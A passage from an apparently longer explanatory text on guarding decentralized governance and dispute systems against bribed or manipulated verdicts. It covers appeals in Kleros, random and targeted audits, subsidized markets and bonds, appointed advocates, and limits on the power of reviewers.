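An appeal lets the losing side ask for a second opinion from people who are harder to influence. Kleros, a service that settles disputes for blockchain projects, draws its jurors by lot, with a chance proportional to the tokens each has staked. As *Accord* (2026) explains, every appeal doubles the panel and adds one. Starting with *n*₀ jurors, the panel after *k* appeals has

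$$n_k = 2^k(n_0+1)-1$$

members, so three jurors become 7, then 15, then 31. Bribing a majority takes 2 jurors at first and 16 after three appeals.

Larger panels also make it less likely that an attacker with a minority of the tokens wins by chance. Suppose an attacker owns 30% of the staked tokens and every other juror votes correctly. The attacker gets a majority about 22% of the time on a panel of 3, 13% on a panel of 7 and 5% on a panel of 15. If the attacker owns 55%, appeals instead raise the chance from 57% with 3 jurors to 65% with 15. Kleros' last resort is then to split the system, which has the difficulties described earlier. Kleros also pays jurors for agreeing with the majority, so doubling the panel increases the bribe an attacker must offer, but the bribe can still succeed without being paid.

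Appeals can instead go to experts, whom people seem to trust more. In a survey experiment on how Facebook should moderate posts, participants strongly preferred expert panels to randomly chosen juries of users, according to *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). A quarter praised the experts' training. Some doubted that users could be impartial about people they liked, and one disliked a random jury because it "could be just about anybody". This trust doesn't show that experts decide correctly, but an organisation whose members reject its juries will have trouble enforcing their verdicts.

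An appeals process can correct a mistake only if someone files an appeal. In the obscure case where 98 honest members voted, perhaps nobody would have noticed that the result was wrong, so the organisation needs its own way to look for mistakes.

### Audits

An organisation can test its judges by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether screeners notice. These tests catch careless or incompetent judges, but rarely an attacker who wants a single verdict and answers every other case honestly. To catch an attacker like this, the test cases would have to resemble the target case closely enough to tempt the attacker to vote dishonestly on them too.

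Alternatively, a trusted group can judge a random share of past cases again. If a fraction *d* of the verdicts are distorted and the group always recognises a distorted one, the chance that *n* audits find at least one is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

If 5% of verdicts are distorted, 59 random audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the group recognises only four in five distorted verdicts, it needs 74 audits. These numbers hardly depend on whether the platform has decided a thousand cases or a million, so random audits can discover widespread manipulation with little work.

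Random audits are nearly useless for finding a single bought verdict. If one of 10,000 cases is distorted, 59 audits have a 0.6% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires 9,500 audits. An organisation that fears this kind of attacker has to choose which cases to audit based on the stakes. For instance, it could re-examine every payment above $50,000 and a random sample of the rest.

Auditing the voters within one suspicious case is much easier, because an attacker who wins against few opponents usually supplies a large share of the votes. In the example, the attacker cast 200 of the 298 votes, so an auditor who picks three voters at random has a more than 96% chance of including at least one the attacker controls. The auditor still has to recognise that voter, which is simple if the voter does not exist and hard if the voter is a real person who took a bribe.

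Election audits are the best-established form of random review. Since 2017, Colorado has compared random samples of paper ballots with the reported results of statewide elections, examining more ballots when a race is close. Because the paper is a separate record of each vote, an audit can show whether somebody changed the count, but it can't detect vote buying.

### Paying people to object

Paid opposition makes it worth somebody's while to look for problems in cases that nobody would otherwise defend. In a prediction market, the organisation can provide the money that informed traders win. Hanson invented the usual tool for this, a pricing program similar to Manifold's. If the price starts at *p*₀ and the true chance is *p*, a trader who moves the price to *p* gains on average

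$$b\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

where *b* is a number that the organisation chooses. Suppose the question is whether a contractor will deliver, the price starts at 50%, and research would show that the true chance is 10%. If *b* is $10,000, the first trader to find this out gains about $3,700 on average, even if no manipulator is active. The organisation can lose at most $6,931 on the question. Doubling *b* doubles both amounts, and it also doubles what an attacker has to spend to move the price.

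There is little direct evidence that subsidies protect a market. In the Manifold experiment, prices recovered more in markets with high trading volume, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment did not vary the subsidy. A market also needs a fact that will eventually settle the bets, and a dispute over a grant or an offensive post may never produce one.

Bonds like Polymarket's work for claims that a court or jury can check. Whoever loses a challenge forfeits their bond. A challenger who wins with probability *q* comes out ahead on average if

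$$qR > (1-q)b + c$$

where *R* is the reward, *b* here is the challenger's own bond and *c* is the cost of checking the claim. With bonds of $750 and a checking cost of $50, a challenger who would receive the whole forfeited bond needs to be at least 53% sure. If half of it goes to the jurors, the challenger needs to be 71% sure. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), a proposal for disputing the accuracy of online content, has the winner share the bond with the jurors in this way. As with trading, the reward doesn't depend on casting the deciding vote.

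Bonds attract challengers, as Polymarket's frequent disputes show, although some of these challengers may also have had bets to protect. Some projects use the same method to certify their own votes. Anyone may assert what the result was, and if someone disputes it, UMA's or Kleros' token holders decide. If an attacker controls the token holders' vote, an honest challenger loses $750, and others will learn not to challenge.

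People also stop challenging claims when few are false. If one claim in a thousand is false and checking each one costs $1, a person spends $1,000 on average to earn a $375 reward. An organisation could plant one false claim among every 200 and pay the same reward for catching it. Each $1 check would then earn about $2 on average, so people would have a reason to keep looking for the rare false claims that were not planted. The organisation would have to withdraw the planted claims before anyone relied on them.

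### An advocate for the absent side

When nobody has a reason to oppose a case, an organisation can appoint someone to oppose it. The Catholic Church did so for centuries with the devil's advocate, an official who argued against proposed saints. The American court that approves secret surveillance normally hears only from the government. Since 2015, federal law has required it to appoint an outside adviser when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate.

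Experiments suggest that hearing both sides can help judges who know less than the debaters. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they had not read, while two AI models that had read it argued for different answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew to be real, an advantage that a panel assessing a forged document would not have.

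The person arguing against a proposal probably also has to mean it. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a member who really disagreed produced more and better ideas than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. An organisation could make its advocate's opposition sincere enough by paying a bonus whenever the panel rejects a proposal. The advocate would then attack good proposals as fiercely as bad ones, so the panel would also need to hear the other side.

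An advocate works well with random selection. In the example with 10,000 members, the advocate can read a proposal on everyone's behalf and present its faults to 101 people who have agreed to listen. Publishing the same objections before an open vote would do much less if only 1% of members were going to vote.

### Who checks the reviewers

Attackers can target the vetoers, auditors and advocates instead. Bribing four members of a seven-person review board is easier than bribing 1,470 members of a large organisation. Reviewers can also abuse their power without outside pressure. At Venus, a cryptocurrency lending project, the vetoer saved the treasury by cancelling a proposal that most of the registered votes supported, but the same power could cancel a decision that an honest majority wanted. Pahari and colleagues conclude that vetoers improve security but "cripple the promise of decentralized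 governance". The threats against futarchy showed that even markets meant to work without trusted people need them.

A few people can still hold such power when there are no reviewers. Half of the 48 projects hold their votes outside the blockchain, and nearly all of these depend on a few trusted people to carry out the results. Those people can block a decision by doing nothing, whereas a formal veto at least makes clear who is responsible.

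Rotation limits how long a corrupt reviewer can do damage and how far ahead an attacker can plan. SuperRare, a marketplace for digital art, regularly elects the people who carry out its decisions. It also checks candidates' identities so it can take a dishonest one to court. But frequent rotation brings in new reviewers, who are less skilled. On Taobao, a juror with typical experience showed 95% less bias towards their own side than a complete beginner.

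Published reasons help outsiders tell a justified veto from a corrupt one. A vetoer who writes "this proposal sends the whole treasury to one wallet" makes a claim anyone can check. If the reason is vague, or the same reviewer accepted a similar proposal a month earlier, members can ask why. Reasons can appear under a reviewer's name only after the case closes, so that a briber doesn't learn beforehand whom to approach.

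The most effective limit is probably to let reviewers delay a decision but not make it. Britain's House of Lords works roughly this way. It can hold up most laws for about a year but can't stop the elected chamber from passing them. In a token vote, a reviewer might suspend a payment once, for two weeks, and send it to a randomly drawn panel. An attacker who corrupts this reviewer to get a theft approved is no better off than if there were no reviewer, and one who wants to block a decision gains only two weeks. That delay is a nuisance for a grant, but it is effectively a veto on correcting a false story just before an election. Urgent decisions therefore need a review that takes hours and a default that does little harm in the meantime.
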